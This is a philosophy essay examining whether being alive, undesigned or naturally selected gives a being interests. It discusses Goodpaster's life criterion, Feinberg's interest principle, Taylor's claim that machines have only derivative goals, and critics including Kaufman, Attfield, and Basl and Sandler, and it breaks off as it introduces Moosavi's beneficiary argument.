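# Does Biological or Natural Origin Decide Which Beings Have Interests?

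## What it means to have an interest, and what "natural" can mean

Moral philosophers disagree about which things a person can benefit or harm for their own sake. Nearly all include human beings, and most include animals that feel pain. They disagree more about things that aren't animals, partly over whether it matters that a thing is alive, that it arose without a designer, or that evolution produced it. Philosophers discuss this question mainly in environmental ethics, where several writers hold that plants have interests and machines don't.

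If someone pours acid over a maple's roots and the tree sickens, it seems right to say that the acid is bad for the maple, even if nobody owns the tree, likes it or knows it is there. If someone drops a laptop and it stops working, the fall is bad for the owner, who loses her work and must buy another machine, but it sounds odd to say that the fall is also bad for the laptop. If this contrast is real, something about the maple accounts for it. The maple is alive, no one designed it, and natural selection shaped its ancestors. The laptop differs in all three respects, so this pair alone cannot show which of them matters, or whether any does. Kenneth Goodpaster bases the distinction on living organisation, Paul Taylor on whose purposes a thing serves, and Gary Varner on a history of natural selection.

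### Having an interest and taking an interest

A small child who knows about sweets and wants them takes an interest in them. She also has an interest in vaccination, even though she has never heard of it and would resist it if she had. Taking an interest requires a mind, but having one seems to require only that something can make the entity better or worse off. An interest here means whatever makes an entity better or worse off for its own sake, whether or not the entity is aware of it.

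An entity with interests has a good of its own, so we can say what benefits or harms it without mentioning anyone else's aims. Sunlight is good for a maple whether or not anyone wants its syrup. Lecture notes on Taylor's position, *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, distinguish welfare interests from preference interests and treat welfare interests as a precondition of moral concern. Stones and piles of sand don't meet this condition because they have no welfare to protect. Korsgaard (2025) claims more broadly in *The Natural History of the Good* that everything good must be good for someone. If so, identifying which beings have a good of their own also tells us where value can exist.

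The case that plants have interests depends on explaining why something like acid rain is bad for maples without appealing to a mind, whether the tree's or anyone else's. Maples dislike nothing, so the explanation can't be that they dislike losing their leaves in August. Nor can it be that walkers enjoy the foliage, because then the good would belong to the walkers.

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) modelled a case for animals on the liberation movements of the time and based it on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Singer holds that a being must be sentient to have interests at all. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against the stone's interests, because nothing he does could affect its welfare. A mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it would suffer. By the same reasoning, a maple that feels nothing has no interests.

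Sentientism is the view that only sentient beings have interests that count morally. Biocentrism is the view that every living thing has interests that count. A sentientist can deny that the maple has interests, as Singer does, or can allow that it has some but deny that they count morally. The choice between these two positions is partly about words, since the acid kills the tree either way. The substantive question is whether the tree's death gives anyone a reason, however slight, to keep the acid away for the tree's sake.

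An entity has moral considerability if moral agents must take its interests into account. In a 1978 paper reprinted in Attfield's *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008), Goodpaster distinguishes considerability from moral significance, the relative weight of a claim. One can therefore hold that a bacterium is morally considerable but that its claim has too little weight to count against washing one's hands. Goodpaster also distinguishes the consideration a person owes in principle from what she can give in practice. She might owe consideration to all living things but, given her psychology and her need to eat, be able to extend it to far fewer.

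Knowing that animals have interests also does not settle how we should treat them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) points out that someone who knew sentientism was true would still need to know whether animals have rights, or how to weigh their interests against those of others, before she could know whether eating meat is wrong. Much of the alarm at the idea that a plant or a machine might have interests comes from assuming that it would then at once acquire something like human rights.

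### Three claims inside the word "natural"

The quickest explanation of the two accidents is that the maple is natural and the laptop is not, but "natural" is hard to define. In *New ethics for a mutant world*, McKeown finds that defining natural things as those that occur naturally is circular. Defining them as "not artificial" requires a definition of "artificial". If artificial things are those that would not exist without human beings, then some vegetables and dog breeds are artificial, because people created them by cross-breeding, even though we ordinarily call them natural.

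Calling a maple "natural" can mean at least three things: that it is alive or made of biological material, that it arose without human design, or that natural selection produced it. All three are true of a wild maple, which is why one word can cover them, but they don't always occur together. A hurricane arises without human design but is neither alive nor a product of selection. A sheep is alive, but breeders chose many of the traits that distinguish it from its wild ancestors. Biologists have rebuilt a bacterium's genome and transferred it to a host cell, where it controls the cell. Being alive also differs from being made of biological material, since a maple table consists of much the same material as a maple tree but isn't alive.

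In *On Nature*, published in 1874, John Stuart Mill distinguished two principal senses of "nature". In the wide sense, nature is every power in the outer or inner world and everything that happens by means of those powers. In the narrow sense, it is only what happens without voluntary and intentional human agency. A ship floats by the same laws as an uprooted tree blown into the water. Mill thought human work consists in moving things into certain places and letting their own properties produce the result, so a laptop is as natural as a maple in the wide sense.

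Mill argued against the old maxim that people ought to follow nature. In the wide sense of "nature", the maxim is pointless because nobody can do anything else. Swallowing poison conforms to the laws of nature as fully as eating dinner does. In the narrow sense, the maxim condemns digging, ploughing and wearing clothes, since the purpose of acting is to change what would otherwise happen. It would also recommend atrocities. Natural events starve, freeze and poison people regardless of what they deserve, and anyone who took that as a model would be a monster. Mill concluded that conformity to nature "has no connection whatever with right and wrong".

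Mill's conclusion is about conduct, so it does not refute someone who thinks that origin bears on which things have interests. But that view also needs a further premise. In the wide sense, everything is natural, so the word cannot distinguish maples from laptops. The narrow sense does distinguish them, but it means only that no human being intended the thing. No human intended hurricanes either, and it would be strange to say that an early end is bad for a hurricane. The missing premise would have to explain why a thing without a human author has a good. Mill also considered a third, ethical sense, in which "nature" simply means what ought to be. He rejected it because people who appeal to nature think they are giving information about the right standard. Likewise, a person who says that the maple has interests because it is natural intends to give a reason, and that reason needs to be spelled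 out.

In *Technology versus Nature*, Rolston adopts both of Mill's senses of "natural" but has little use for the wide one, because saying that everything is natural is about as informative as saying that everything that is, exists. Wild geese and a Boeing 777 both fly by the laws of aerodynamics, but Rolston thinks the philosophical work begins only after we have noted this. Beavers also build dams, but Rolston argues that they do not draw up plans, research better materials or hand down a growing body of technique, whereas humans rebuild their surroundings deliberately and cumulatively. This is a good defence of the narrow sense as marking a real difference, but it does not address interests, because Rolston is concerned with conserving wild nature, and the value of an untouched forest is different from the good of any tree in it.

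Some of the force of "artificial" comes only from its tone. Rolston observes that "artifact" is merely descriptive, while "artificial" suggests a poor substitute, as an artificial leg is for someone who has lost a real one. "Synthetic" once had the same negative connotation but has largely lost it, now that synthetic rubber makes better tires than natural rubber. An artifact is only a thing that someone makes intentionally for a purpose, and this definition doesn't prevent it from being alive, so a reader who feels sure that an artificial organism must lack something might reconsider using the word "artifact" instead.

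Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, survey theories about both natural and artificial things, and they use the two words as convenient categories. They note that physics applies equally to machines and animals, and that human activity has altered so much of the planet that much of the "natural" environment is to some extent an artifact. Loose labels do no harm in a survey, but a philosopher who makes a thing's interests depend on whether it is natural or artificial has to say which distinction between the two they mean.

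### The relevant-difference test

Suppose a philosopher claims that a maple has interests and a laptop has none because natural selection produced only the maple. A critic will call this distinction arbitrary. The usual way to settle such a charge is to require anyone who treats two things differently to name a relevant difference, meaning one that explains the treatment. Because any two things differ somehow, merely finding a difference isn't enough. Only the maple has bark, for example, but that doesn't explain why only the maple would have interests.

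The demand is familiar from arguments about race and sex, and Singer extended it to species. Racists give greater weight to the interests of their own race when interests clash, and speciesists, a word Singer took from Richard Ryder, do the same for their own species. Singer considers the pattern identical because neither race nor species justifies giving less weight to similar suffering. Singer objects just as strongly to more respectable boundaries, such as intelligence or rationality, and asks why someone who draws the line there would not choose skin colour instead.

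Whether a difference is relevant depends on the treatment in question. Skin colour is relevant to who most needs sun cream but not to who may vote. Singer agrees that it is meaningless to speak of a pig's right to vote, because a pig cannot vote, but he denies that this affects whether its pain counts. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, a critical discussion of Singer, points out that the claim that women cannot benefit from education is false and so cannot justify keeping them out of school, whereas the same claim about cows and dogs is true. It argues that intelligence is relevant because of its connection with moral responsibility. One may doubt that this connection makes a cow's pain matter less, but it is the right kind of answer because it explains why intelligence would be relevant.

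The test needs some care when it is applied to origins instead of species. Singer starts with beings that can suffer and asks why some of their suffering should count for less. With the maple and the laptop, the dispute is over whether there are any interests to count. The difference between them must therefore explain how one can be better or worse off while the other cannot. Being alive is a difference, but it explains this only if someone adds what living things do, or are, that gives them a good of their own.

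The test also can't settle which verdict is right. If nothing relevant separates the maple from the laptop, then either both have interests or neither does. A story Singer tells shows how people can accept the same parallel and draw opposite conclusions from it. After Mary Wollstonecraft published her defence of women's rights in 1792, an anonymous satire called *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* replied that her reasoning would apply equally well to dogs, cats and horses. It treated rights for brutes as absurd and concluded that the reasoning must be unsound for women too. Singer finds nothing absurd in extending equality of consideration to animals, so he uses the same parallel to argue for them.

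Saying that origin makes some moral difference is also much weaker than saying that it is decisive. If origin is decisive, a thing with the wrong origin has no interests, whatever else is true of it. The weaker claim can be true in several ways that leave this open. Origin might be evidence, if things with a certain history are more likely to have feelings. It might also change what particular people owe, since someone who makes a creature may take on duties that a passer-by does not have. Establishing one of these does not show that the maple has interests because of where it came from.

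### Eight cases

The maple and the laptop differ in too many ways at once. The eight cases below are better tests because they combine the features in unusual ways. "Designed" means that someone planned how the thing is organised. "Selected" means that some earlier process kept or chose its parts for their effects. Each entry names that process, because philosophers dispute whether a designer's choice plays the same role as natural selection. "Self-maintaining" means that the thing's own activity keeps up the conditions it needs to continue.

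| Case | Living | Designed | Selected | Self-maintaining | Sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Yes | No | Yes, by nature | Yes | No |
| Bred sheep | Yes | In part | Yes, by nature and by breeders | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic bacterium | Yes | Yes, wholly or in part | Yes, by designers and often partly by nature | Yes | No |
| Flower formed by chance | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Program produced by simulated evolution | No | Only indirectly | Yes, inside the simulation | Not usually | No |
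| Candle flame | No | No, though the candle is | No | Yes, in a minimal way | No |
| Car | No | Yes | Only by its makers | Barely | No |
| Imagined sentient machine | No | Yes | Only by its makers | Unspecified | Yes, by stipulation |

The flower formed by chance is a philosopher's thought experiment in which particles happen to fall together into an exact duplicate of an ordinary flower. It photosynthesises and makes nectar like any other flower, but it has no ancestors. The evolved program comes from a method that programmers use in practice. They generate many variant programs, score each on a task, copy the best with random changes, and repeat this over many generations. Nobody plans the resulting code, although somebody chooses the task.

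A candle flame melts the wax, the wick draws up the liquid, and the burning vapour supplies the heat that melts more wax. The flame sustains itself this way until the fuel runs out. A car regulates the temperature of its engine but cannot replace a worn brake pad.

The entries for sentience are the least certain. Owe and colleagues cite research that considers sentience in plants and even in single-celled organisms, so the "No" beside the oak and the bacterium reflects the ordinary view, not a settled result. The machine in the last row is sentient only by assumption. We include it to vary origin while holding sentience fixed, which comparing a maple with a laptop cannot do.

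## Goodpaster's argument that life is the only non-arbitrary line

Kenneth Goodpaster developed his case for plants partly in reply to Feinberg (1974), who had denied that plants can have rights. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg wanted to show that people not yet born can have rights against the living. He therefore needed a general account of which beings can have rights, and he tested it on dogs, trees and buildings before turning to future people.

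### Feinberg's interest principle

Feinberg's answer, which he calls the interest principle, is that the beings who can have rights are those who have interests or can have them. His first argument for it concerns representation:

1. A being can have rights only if someone can represent it.
2. Nobody can represent a being that has no interests.
3. So a being without interests cannot have rights.

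Infants and animals cannot press claims themselves, so they need representatives. Lawyers and trustees already represent infants, and Feinberg sees no reason why they couldn't represent a dog whose owner left it money. A representative can use her own expert judgement instead of passing on instructions, even if her client does nothing at all. But she must have something to speak for, and Feinberg thinks this can only be her client's interests.

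The second argument is that a being can have rights only if others can benefit it in its own person. A being without interests has no good of its own, so nobody can benefit or harm it.

Both arguments exclude what Feinberg calls mere things, such as a beautiful wilderness or the Taj Mahal. Custodians may have a duty to keep the Taj Mahal in repair, but they do it for the nation and for people who love art. Feinberg treats the two examples alike, although one is natural and the other is an artifact. Neither has a good, because neither has what he calls a conative life, meaning wants, drives or tendencies of its own.

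Feinberg finds trees a harder case. He grants that they are not mere things, because they grow according to inherited propensities, but he denies that they have interests, because they have no minds. He argues that interests consist of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary beliefs. To want one thing as a means to another, a creature must in some way expect the first to lead to the second. A creature that came into existence "wound up" to pursue something, with no beliefs about it, would have a propensity but no desire.

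Feinberg thinks a being needs a mind to have interests, but that it can be harmed without noticing. If someone libels a man among strangers in a remote part of the country, Feinberg thinks this injures the man even if he never hears of it, because he has an interest in his reputation.

People nevertheless talk about what plants need. Feinberg replies that "need" has two senses. A thing may need something to reach a goal or perform a function, or because going without would be bad for it. A car needs petrol only in the first sense, since running out isn't bad for the car. Feinberg thinks a tree needs water in the same way. Plants may need things to discharge their functions, he writes, "but their functions are assigned by human interests, not their own".

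Feinberg's evidence comes from gardening. When a gardener pinches off dead flowers before they set seed, the bush blooms again and people say it is flourishing, although she has prevented it from doing what it would have done by itself. Feinberg concludes that the interest in its flourishing is hers. But the example also counts against him, because she can thwart the bush only if it was already doing something she had not assigned to it, namely making seeds. He concedes in a footnote that people also speak of weeds as flourishing, and puts this down to irony or metaphor. This reply is weak, because a botanist who reports that a weed flourishes in poor soil is not being ironic, and she does not seem to be using Feinberg's metaphor, which compares the weed to a prosperous businessman.

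### Two readings of "interests"

In his 1978 paper "On Being Morally Considerable", Goodpaster applied both arguments to moral considerability instead of rights, since a person might owe a tree some consideration even if trees have no rights. He did not dispute that moral agents must be able to represent and benefit whatever they consider, but he objected to the premises that nobody can represent or benefit a being without interests, because "interests" can mean two things in them.

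On the wide reading, anything with tendencies and natural fulfilments of its own has interests, so only mere things lack them. The narrow reading requires desires and beliefs for having interests, which rules out plants as well. The premises are plausible on the wide reading, since it is hard to see what an advocate for a heap of gravel would ask for, but on the narrow reading they imply that nobody could speak for a tree or do it any good. Goodpaster sees nothing absurd in speaking up for a tree's need for sun and water when someone proposes to pave the ground around it. Feinberg's own account of representation supports Goodpaster here, because if a wholly passive client can have an expert advocate, a botanist could act for a tree.

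Goodpaster also argues that Feinberg's own description of mere things does not exclude plants. When Feinberg explains why the Taj Mahal has no interests, he lists what it lacks, from conscious wishes to "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". A maple has the last three, so the explanation does not apply to it. Feinberg excludes plants only by adding, a few pages later, that interests require beliefs, and neither of his two arguments supports this requirement. Goodpaster also rejects the claim that human interests assign plants their functions, replying that no human interest gave trees the task of growing or maintaining themselves.

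This criticism of the two arguments is sound, but it proves less than Goodpaster wants. He concludes that the interest principle must either cover everything alive or rest on an arbitrary demand for psychological capacities. A sentientist can answer that the demand isn't arbitrary, because only a being with experiences has a point of view from which its life can go well or badly. *Reply to William Godfrey-Smith* (1980) also resists the expansion, admitting sentient animals to the moral community but denying that the interest principle requires extending rights as far as Godfrey-Smith had argued. Once the ambiguity is clear, plants could still have interests, but Goodpaster has yet to show that they do.

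### Sentience as a means of staying alive

Goodpaster next suggests that pleasure and pain evolved because they helped organisms anticipate and avoid threats to their lives. An animal that feels heat, for example, pulls its paw away before the burn gets worse. If living things evolved feeling because it helped them stay alive, it seems odd to give moral weight to the feeling and none to the life it protects. He adds that evolution might have produced beings that protected themselves without feeling pleasure or pain.

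Goodpaster says only that the biology suggests his conclusion, and his caution is justified. What a capacity evolved to do does not necessarily determine what matters about it. Curiosity may have spread among our ancestors because it helped them find food, but nobody infers that astronomy matters only if it helps people find food. The same reasoning would also move the line from life to reproduction, where Goodpaster does not want to draw it. Natural selection favours survival only to the extent that it helps an organism leave descendants, which is why a Pacific salmon can spawn and then die. If sentience matters less because it serves life, then life should matter less because it serves reproduction.

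### Sayre's definition of life

Goodpaster's criterion is simply being alive. He appeals to evolution when discussing the role of sentience, but it is not part of the criterion. He answers the objection that "alive" is too vague to serve as a criterion with a definition from Kenneth Sayre's *Cybernetics and the Philosophy of Mind* (1976). Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Sayre defines a living system by its "persistent state of low entropy", which metabolic processes sustain and homeostatic feedback keeps in equilibrium with the environment.

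Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder. A dead leaf browns, crumbles and becomes part of the soil. A living leaf delays this through its metabolism, which includes capturing energy from light, building sugars and repairing tissues. Homeostatic feedback corrects departures from the conditions the organism needs. When a maple loses water too fast, for example, the pores in its leaves close and slow the loss. "Equilibrium" here means a stable relation that the organism has to keep working to preserve. The word can mislead because a maple in complete physical equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead.

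Goodpaster thinks the definition helps to explain what moral agents respect when they respect life, which is organisation that sustains itself against the tendency to fall apart. The definition also suggests a reply about the car, which relies on its owner for petrol and needs petrol only for the owner's purposes.

The definition describes only what a system does now. It does not mention natural selection or require that the system had no designer. A flower assembled by chance would meet it as fully as one grown from seed, and so would a bacterium whose genome people had written. People call a maple natural because it is alive, evolved by natural selection, and had no designer. Goodpaster therefore relies only on the first of these facts.

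Whether a machine could meet the definition depends on the word "metabolic". If it covers only the chemistry of cells, a machine made of metal and silicon could never qualify, but Goodpaster would then have to say why that chemistry matters when another process performs the same function. If it covers any process by which a system gathers energy and uses it to stay organised, a robot could qualify if it found its own fuel, replaced its own worn parts and regulated the conditions on which it depended. The second reading fits better with a book on cybernetics and with the value Goodpaster places on self-sustaining organisation. It implies that such a robot would be alive and have interests even if engineers had built it to mine copper. A laptop would still fail the criterion because it does not sustain itself in this way, but being manufactured would not by itself disqualify a machine.

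Other accounts that separate living things from machines have the same feature. *What is sentience?* classes machines with rocks and mountains as "mere objects" and contrasts them with plants, which metabolise, grow, adapt and reproduce. A machine that did all four would seem to belong with the plants. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, in *Consider the Xenobot*, report that environmental philosophers exclude intelligent machines for being neither alive nor natural. They propose a standard strict enough to satisfy nearly all of these philosophers. It requires a candidate to be an individual, be alive and pursue biological goals such as self-preservation and replication. They argue that a living machine can meet it. To exclude such a machine, one would have to add a condition about its maker, as Taylor does when he argues that machines have only the purposes their makers give them.

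Sayre's definition might also fit things much larger than organisms. Goodpaster considered the objection that it would be absurd to count the whole biosphere as alive. He replied that if the biosphere does behave as the definition requires, he saw no reason to deny it consideration. Fifteen years later, in *Moral Consideration and the Environment*, Goodpaster (1993) explained that he had included ecosystems for consistency, because they share the essential traits of self-sustaining organisms. He writes that the implications for endangered species and pollution followed from the argument and were not its source. Feinberg, by contrast, held that individual elephants can have interests but the species cannot, because a collection as such has no beliefs or desires.

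If the biosphere has interests, it did not get them from natural selection in the way that an organism might, because there was never a population of biospheres in which the better-regulated ones left more offspring. But it is hard to say what would be good or bad for the biosphere, whereas acid at a maple's roots clearly harms the tree. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned many organisms but also made animal life possible. The biosphere sustained itself before and after, so Sayre's definition does not tell us whether the change harmed it.

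Goodpaster also warns against inferring too quickly that something with a "sake" has a "stake". In his view, someone who grants that an ecosystem has interests need not decide what to do by adding its gains and losses to everyone else's.

### Why not everything that exists?

Goodpaster had accused other philosophers of drawing the line too narrowly, and W. Murray Hunt soon accused him of the same. In "Are Mere Things Morally Considerable?" (1980), Hunt argued that "being in existence", as Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj quote his criterion, is no more arbitrary than being alive. Some of Goodpaster's own reasoning can be extended to support this. He thought that minds were too sophisticated a requirement for considerability, and one could say the same of metabolism. If feeling serves life, metabolism serves the continued existence of a body. Like the satirist who answered Wollstonecraft, a person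 can press this challenge while thinking its conclusion absurd.

Goodpaster replied the same year in *On stopping at everything* (1980). He argued that morality has a more than accidental connection with doing good and avoiding harm, and that these ideas "misfire completely" where there is nothing to benefit or harm. He concluded that the line belongs at life, because we can intelligibly say that living things have interests but not that inanimate objects do.

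The claim about morality does not depend on any view about stones or trees, so someone could accept it and still wonder which things a person can benefit. Some philosophers reject the claim. Regan (1981), in *The Nature and Possibility of an Environmental Ethic*, argues that natural objects without consciousness can have value in their own right. Brennan (1984), in *The Moral Standing of Natural Objects*, argues that even nonliving things deserve a significant moral status. If either is right, a person might have a reason to leave a canyon alone even though it has nothing to gain or lose. That would make Goodpaster's picture of morality too narrow, but it would not give the canyon interests.

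Goodpaster's claim about inanimate objects is closer to the point in dispute. Hunt asks why being alive should matter, and Goodpaster answers that only living things have interests. Without a further reason, this restates his position. When Feinberg similarly denied that trees could have interests because they are mindless, Goodpaster rightly asked for an argument, so Hunt may ask Goodpaster for one too.

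Sayre's definition of life could show why being alive is relevant to having interests. If someone splits a boulder in half, nothing about the boulder makes two pieces a worse result than one. A gashed maple, however, walls off the damaged wood and grows new tissue around the wound. Its processes tend to keep it in a particular condition, which an observer can discover without asking what anybody wants. This difference at least partly establishes the relevance of life, because it begins to explain how the maple could do badly when the boulder could not.

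Oderberg (2014), in *Being and Goodness*, would not accept the contrast as it stands. He holds that nonliving things also have natural tendencies, which he calls appetites, and that "good" in its non-moral sense means the fulfilment of an appetite. He counts continued existence as a fulfilment for every enduring thing, so the boulder would lose something when it split. But his central example of inorganic goodness is being a good instance of a geometrical kind, and drawing a triangle more accurately does not benefit the triangle. A defender of Hunt's criterion would have to show that continued existence is good for the boulder in a stronger sense than accuracy is good for the triangle.

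So Goodpaster's answer to Hunt avoids assuming the point in dispute only if he backs it with his account of living organisation. Even then, it gives a better reason for excluding boulders than for including maples. Varner, who agrees that plants have interests, objects that Goodpaster never shows why their needs are morally relevant. Goodpaster does show that a tree's needs are its own, in the sense that no person assigned them. But the claim that a tree needs water to keep itself organised still uses "need" in the same sense as the claim that the car needs petrol. It takes a further step to say that going without water is bad for the tree.

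Goodpaster could point out that the tree, unlike the car, maintains itself. Later theories are attempts to explain how a thing can have a good in terms of this self-maintenance. Varner appeals instead to the tree's evolutionary past, which Sayre's definition leaves out.

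## Taylor's argument that machines only borrow their purposes

Goodpaster rejected Feinberg's comparison between a tree's need for water and a car's need for petrol, but did not make clear what was wrong with it. Paul Taylor answered in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that a car serves its driver's purposes, while a tree grows for its own sake.

### A teleological centre of life

Taylor describes every organism as a teleological (goal-directed) centre of life, "pursuing its own good in its own ...". A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the glass, and if someone turns the pot, it slowly bends back. Its roots grow towards moisture. These activities all help keep the plant alive until it can set seed, so an observer can judge whether any event helps or hinders it. The lecture notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* call this a "point of view", though one without any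 experience in it. A bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree from that point of view, even though the tree feels no pain.

Moosavi notes in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that Taylor reserves the word "interests" for beings that take an interest in things. Taylor therefore says that a tree has a good of its own rather than interests, but this is only a difference in wording.

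Taylor's fullest example is a butterfly. In Wheeler's (2005) breakdown of the example in *Under Darwin's Cosh?*, a butterfly has had a good life if it passes normally through the stages of egg, larva and pupa, lives as a healthy adult, copes with its surroundings, and keeps up the biological functions normal for its species throughout its life. An entomologist can find out whether a given butterfly did so. The standard varies with the species, so a painted lady that emerges from its pupa without usable wings is in serious trouble, but a female vapourer moth normally has no usable wings. Wheeler regards this reliance on species-specific natures as Aristotelian and thinks it conflicts with the usual understanding of Darwin, though he suggests that research on how organisms organise themselves during development might rescue it.

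A watch can also work well or badly, and people say that regular servicing is good for it. Wheeler points out that anyone explaining what this means must soon mention someone else, such as the designer who wanted an accurate timepiece or the wearer who has a train to catch. But he can explain how a hernia operation would be good for his father without mentioning anyone else. Taylor claims that the butterfly is like the father in this respect.

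Taylor grants that some machines pursue goals of some kind. He writes that "the goals of a machine are derivative", whereas those of a living thing are "original". A derivative purpose is one that a thing has only through its relation to another being's purposes. The lecture notes explain that when a driver says her car needs oil, the need is really hers, and they reach the same conclusion about guided missiles. Taylor can therefore admit that a missile steers towards its target as truly as a seedling bends towards the light, and deny only that hitting the target does the missile any good.

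### What Taylor leaves open

*La ética del respeto a la naturaleza* (Taylor, 2005), the Spanish translation of a 1981 article, leaves open whether machines have a good of their own, particularly machines that regulate themselves as well as pursuing goals. In a footnote that refers to *Brainstorms*, a collection of essays on the mind by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Taylor adds that if machines come to work as our brains do, we might well come to regard them as proper subjects of moral consideration.

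In *Respect for Nature*, Taylor is firmer about existing machines but still cautious about future ones. According to Wheeler, he leaves open whether people might one day have to say that a robot has a good of its own, independent of its designer's purposes. Taylor writes that if artificial intelligence did appear, "another system of ethics might have to be applied" to it. Wheeler finds it unclear whether Taylor would count such a robot as alive. Taylor seems unsure himself, since he adds "organisms?" in brackets after referring to "mechanisms" of artificial intelligence.

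Taylor's ethics concerns wild plants and animals. But in the 1981 article he says he does not deny that living things have a good of their own, in the same sense as wild ones, when humans have controlled their genetic origin and surroundings for human ends. So he cannot think that a thing lacks a good merely because people made it, even for their own use. "Derivative" has to mean something narrower than "made by people for their own use", and he does not say exactly what.

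### Missiles without their makers

A machine's goals might be derivative in the sense that nobody can identify them without knowing what its makers intended. Varner offers a counterexample in which alien scientists find some of our missiles and study how they behave. The scientists know nothing about the people who built the missiles, but they can still identify the goal the missiles steer towards.

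Varner is right about this reading, but Taylor has a reply. Suppose that one of the missiles follows heat and chases a decoy flare. The aliens see it pursue and reach the hottest object in the sky, while the air force sees it miss. Nothing in the missile's own condition favours one description over the other, because the missile blows up either way. When a moth spirals into a candle, by contrast, an observer can tell that things have gone badly for the moth without knowing anyone's plans. The aliens can discover what the missile tends to do, but they cannot infer from this that anything would be good or bad for it.

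The reply has a drawback, though, because it makes the source of the missile's goal irrelevant. The question becomes whether achieving the goal affects how well the missile itself fares, and it is doubtful whether "derivative" is a good name for that.

### Kaufman and Attfield on machines' ends

Frederik Kaufman made a broader attack in "Machines, Sentience and the Scope of Morality" (1994). He argued that if trees have interests then so do machines, and that we should therefore restrict interests to beings capable of preferences. He thought the difference between having ends of one's own and having derivative ends could not be crucial, because talk of ends is only a convenient way to describe behaviour that has an ordinary causal explanation. Engineers understand the machines they build, so they can easily stop talking about what a machine is trying to do. We understand plants less well,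 so the habit is harder to break, but Kaufman held that plants are mechanisms too, whatever environmental philosophers say about their ends.

Robin Attfield, whom Kaufman had criticised, replied in 1995 in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*. He begins by applying the argument to people. Kaufman allows that on some views people are mechanisms too. If we should stop talking about ends whenever we have a causal explanation, then people might have no ends. Kaufman might not mind, because he bases interests on preferences. But preferences presumably have causes too, so he would need to explain why a causal explanation rules out ends but not preferences.

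Attfield also thinks that Kaufman has confused two senses of "end". A mechanic who understands every part of a lawnmower will still say that it is for cutting grass, because that purpose comes from its designers and users. The statement is therefore not a stopgap until someone understands the engine. Living systems generally lack purposes of this kind, though genetically engineered organisms are a partial exception. He adds that if machines get their purposes from conscious beings, there must ultimately be conscious beings that are not machines. This is true if a machine is by definition something with a maker, but the first makers could still have been mechanisms in Kaufman's sense, which does not depend on having a maker.

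Part of Attfield's reply abandons the claim that plants have ends, because he takes having ends of one's own to mean having conscious purposes, which plants lack. He thinks a plant flourishes by developing the inherited capacities characteristic of its kind, and that it can be healthy or unhealthy. Health does not depend on preferences, since a person's health can improve or decline while she is asleep or in a coma. He concludes that anything capable of health can benefit or be harmed.

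This is a good objection to the view that only a person's actual preferences matter, but Kaufman also counts what someone "would desire under idealized conditions." A patient in a coma would want her infection to clear up if she could think about it, so he can agree that the infection is bad for her. There is no comparable account of what an oak would want. Kaufman can accept that the oak is diseased and still deny that the disease is bad for it, just as an engineer can accept that a bridge is corroded without thinking the corrosion is bad for the bridge. The example therefore doesn't settle their disagreement about plants.

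Unlike Taylor, Attfield concedes that the possibility of damaging a refrigerator strongly suggests that it has some sort of good. But he points out that people speak of damaging and repairing machines, whereas they speak of harming and healing living things. He thinks the words differ because a machine's good depends entirely on human purposes. Usage is less consistent than he suggests, since people also say that frost damages crops and that surgeons repair heart valves. Even if it were consistent, it might only reflect what English speakers already believe about machines.

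Taylor has a stronger argument when he says that a lawnmower cannot grow, maintain itself or reproduce, and so has no health to lose. He relies on the same capacities when he allows that an organism without any ancestors would have interests. But this brings him close to Goodpaster, because he now excludes the lawnmower for lacking these capacities. It no longer matters that its purposes came from somebody else, and a machine that did grow, maintain itself and reproduce would seem to have interests.

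### Two readings of "derivative"

In two 2013 papers, John Basl and Ronald Sandler tried to work out what Taylor could mean by "derivative". They distinguished explanatory derivativeness from use derivativeness and argued that neither prevents a thing from having a good of its own.

A thing's goals are explanatorily derivative if we can explain why it has them only by referring to the aims of other beings. A clock's parts move as they do because a clockmaker wanted to keep time. Basl and Sandler compare the clock with a child whose parents use genetics and upbringing to dispose her towards a career in music. She grows up wanting to be a musician and works hard at it. Her parents' intentions help explain her goal, but it still belongs to her. Basl and Sandler conclude that explaining why a goal exists is different from determining whose goal it is.

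They also deny that the goals of wild organisms are independent of other beings. Poison ivy produces its toxin because the toxin discouraged animals from eating earlier plants, so any explanation of the toxin must include those animals. Taylor could reply that the animals did not intend the ivy to become poisonous, whereas clockmakers do intend clocks to keep time. The musician example is meant to answer this reply, because her parents also intended her to have her goal.

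The musician example shows that a goal can be someone's own even if another person deliberately produced it. The goal is hers because she wants to play music, but clocks and trees don't want anything. The example therefore answers an objection to saying that a machine's goals are its own, without giving a positive reason to say so. It gives no such reason for trees either, so Taylor still has to explain what makes a goal belong to something without a mind.

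Use derivativeness concerns what a thing is for. People make most artifacts to use them, and Taylor might think this is why a machine's goals don't count as its own. But people also bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, and breaking a sheepdog's leg is bad for the dog as well as for the shepherd. A blueberry bush is a better test because it doesn't feel pain. Growers have bred blueberries for larger crops and tastier fruit. In alkaline soil, a bush grows slowly and becomes less hardy and more prone to disease. The grower loses fruit, but the soil also seems bad for the bush, as it would be for a wild one. Taylor would probably agree, given what he says in the 1981 article about organisms produced for human ends.

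Saying that being made for use rules out interests only in nonliving things would exclude coffee mugs but not blueberries. Basl and Sandler point out that this gives up the original criterion, because the distinction between living and nonliving things would then decide which things have interests. They found no sense of "derivative" that both separates organisms from artifacts and explains why only organisms should have interests, so they accepted that artifacts have interests too.

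### Moosavi's beneficiary argument

Parisa Moosavi thinks Taylor was right and his critics have misread him. Basl and Sandler's two readings of his argument both concern how a machine came to have its goals or why anyone made it. Moosavi asks instead who benefits when a goal is achieved.

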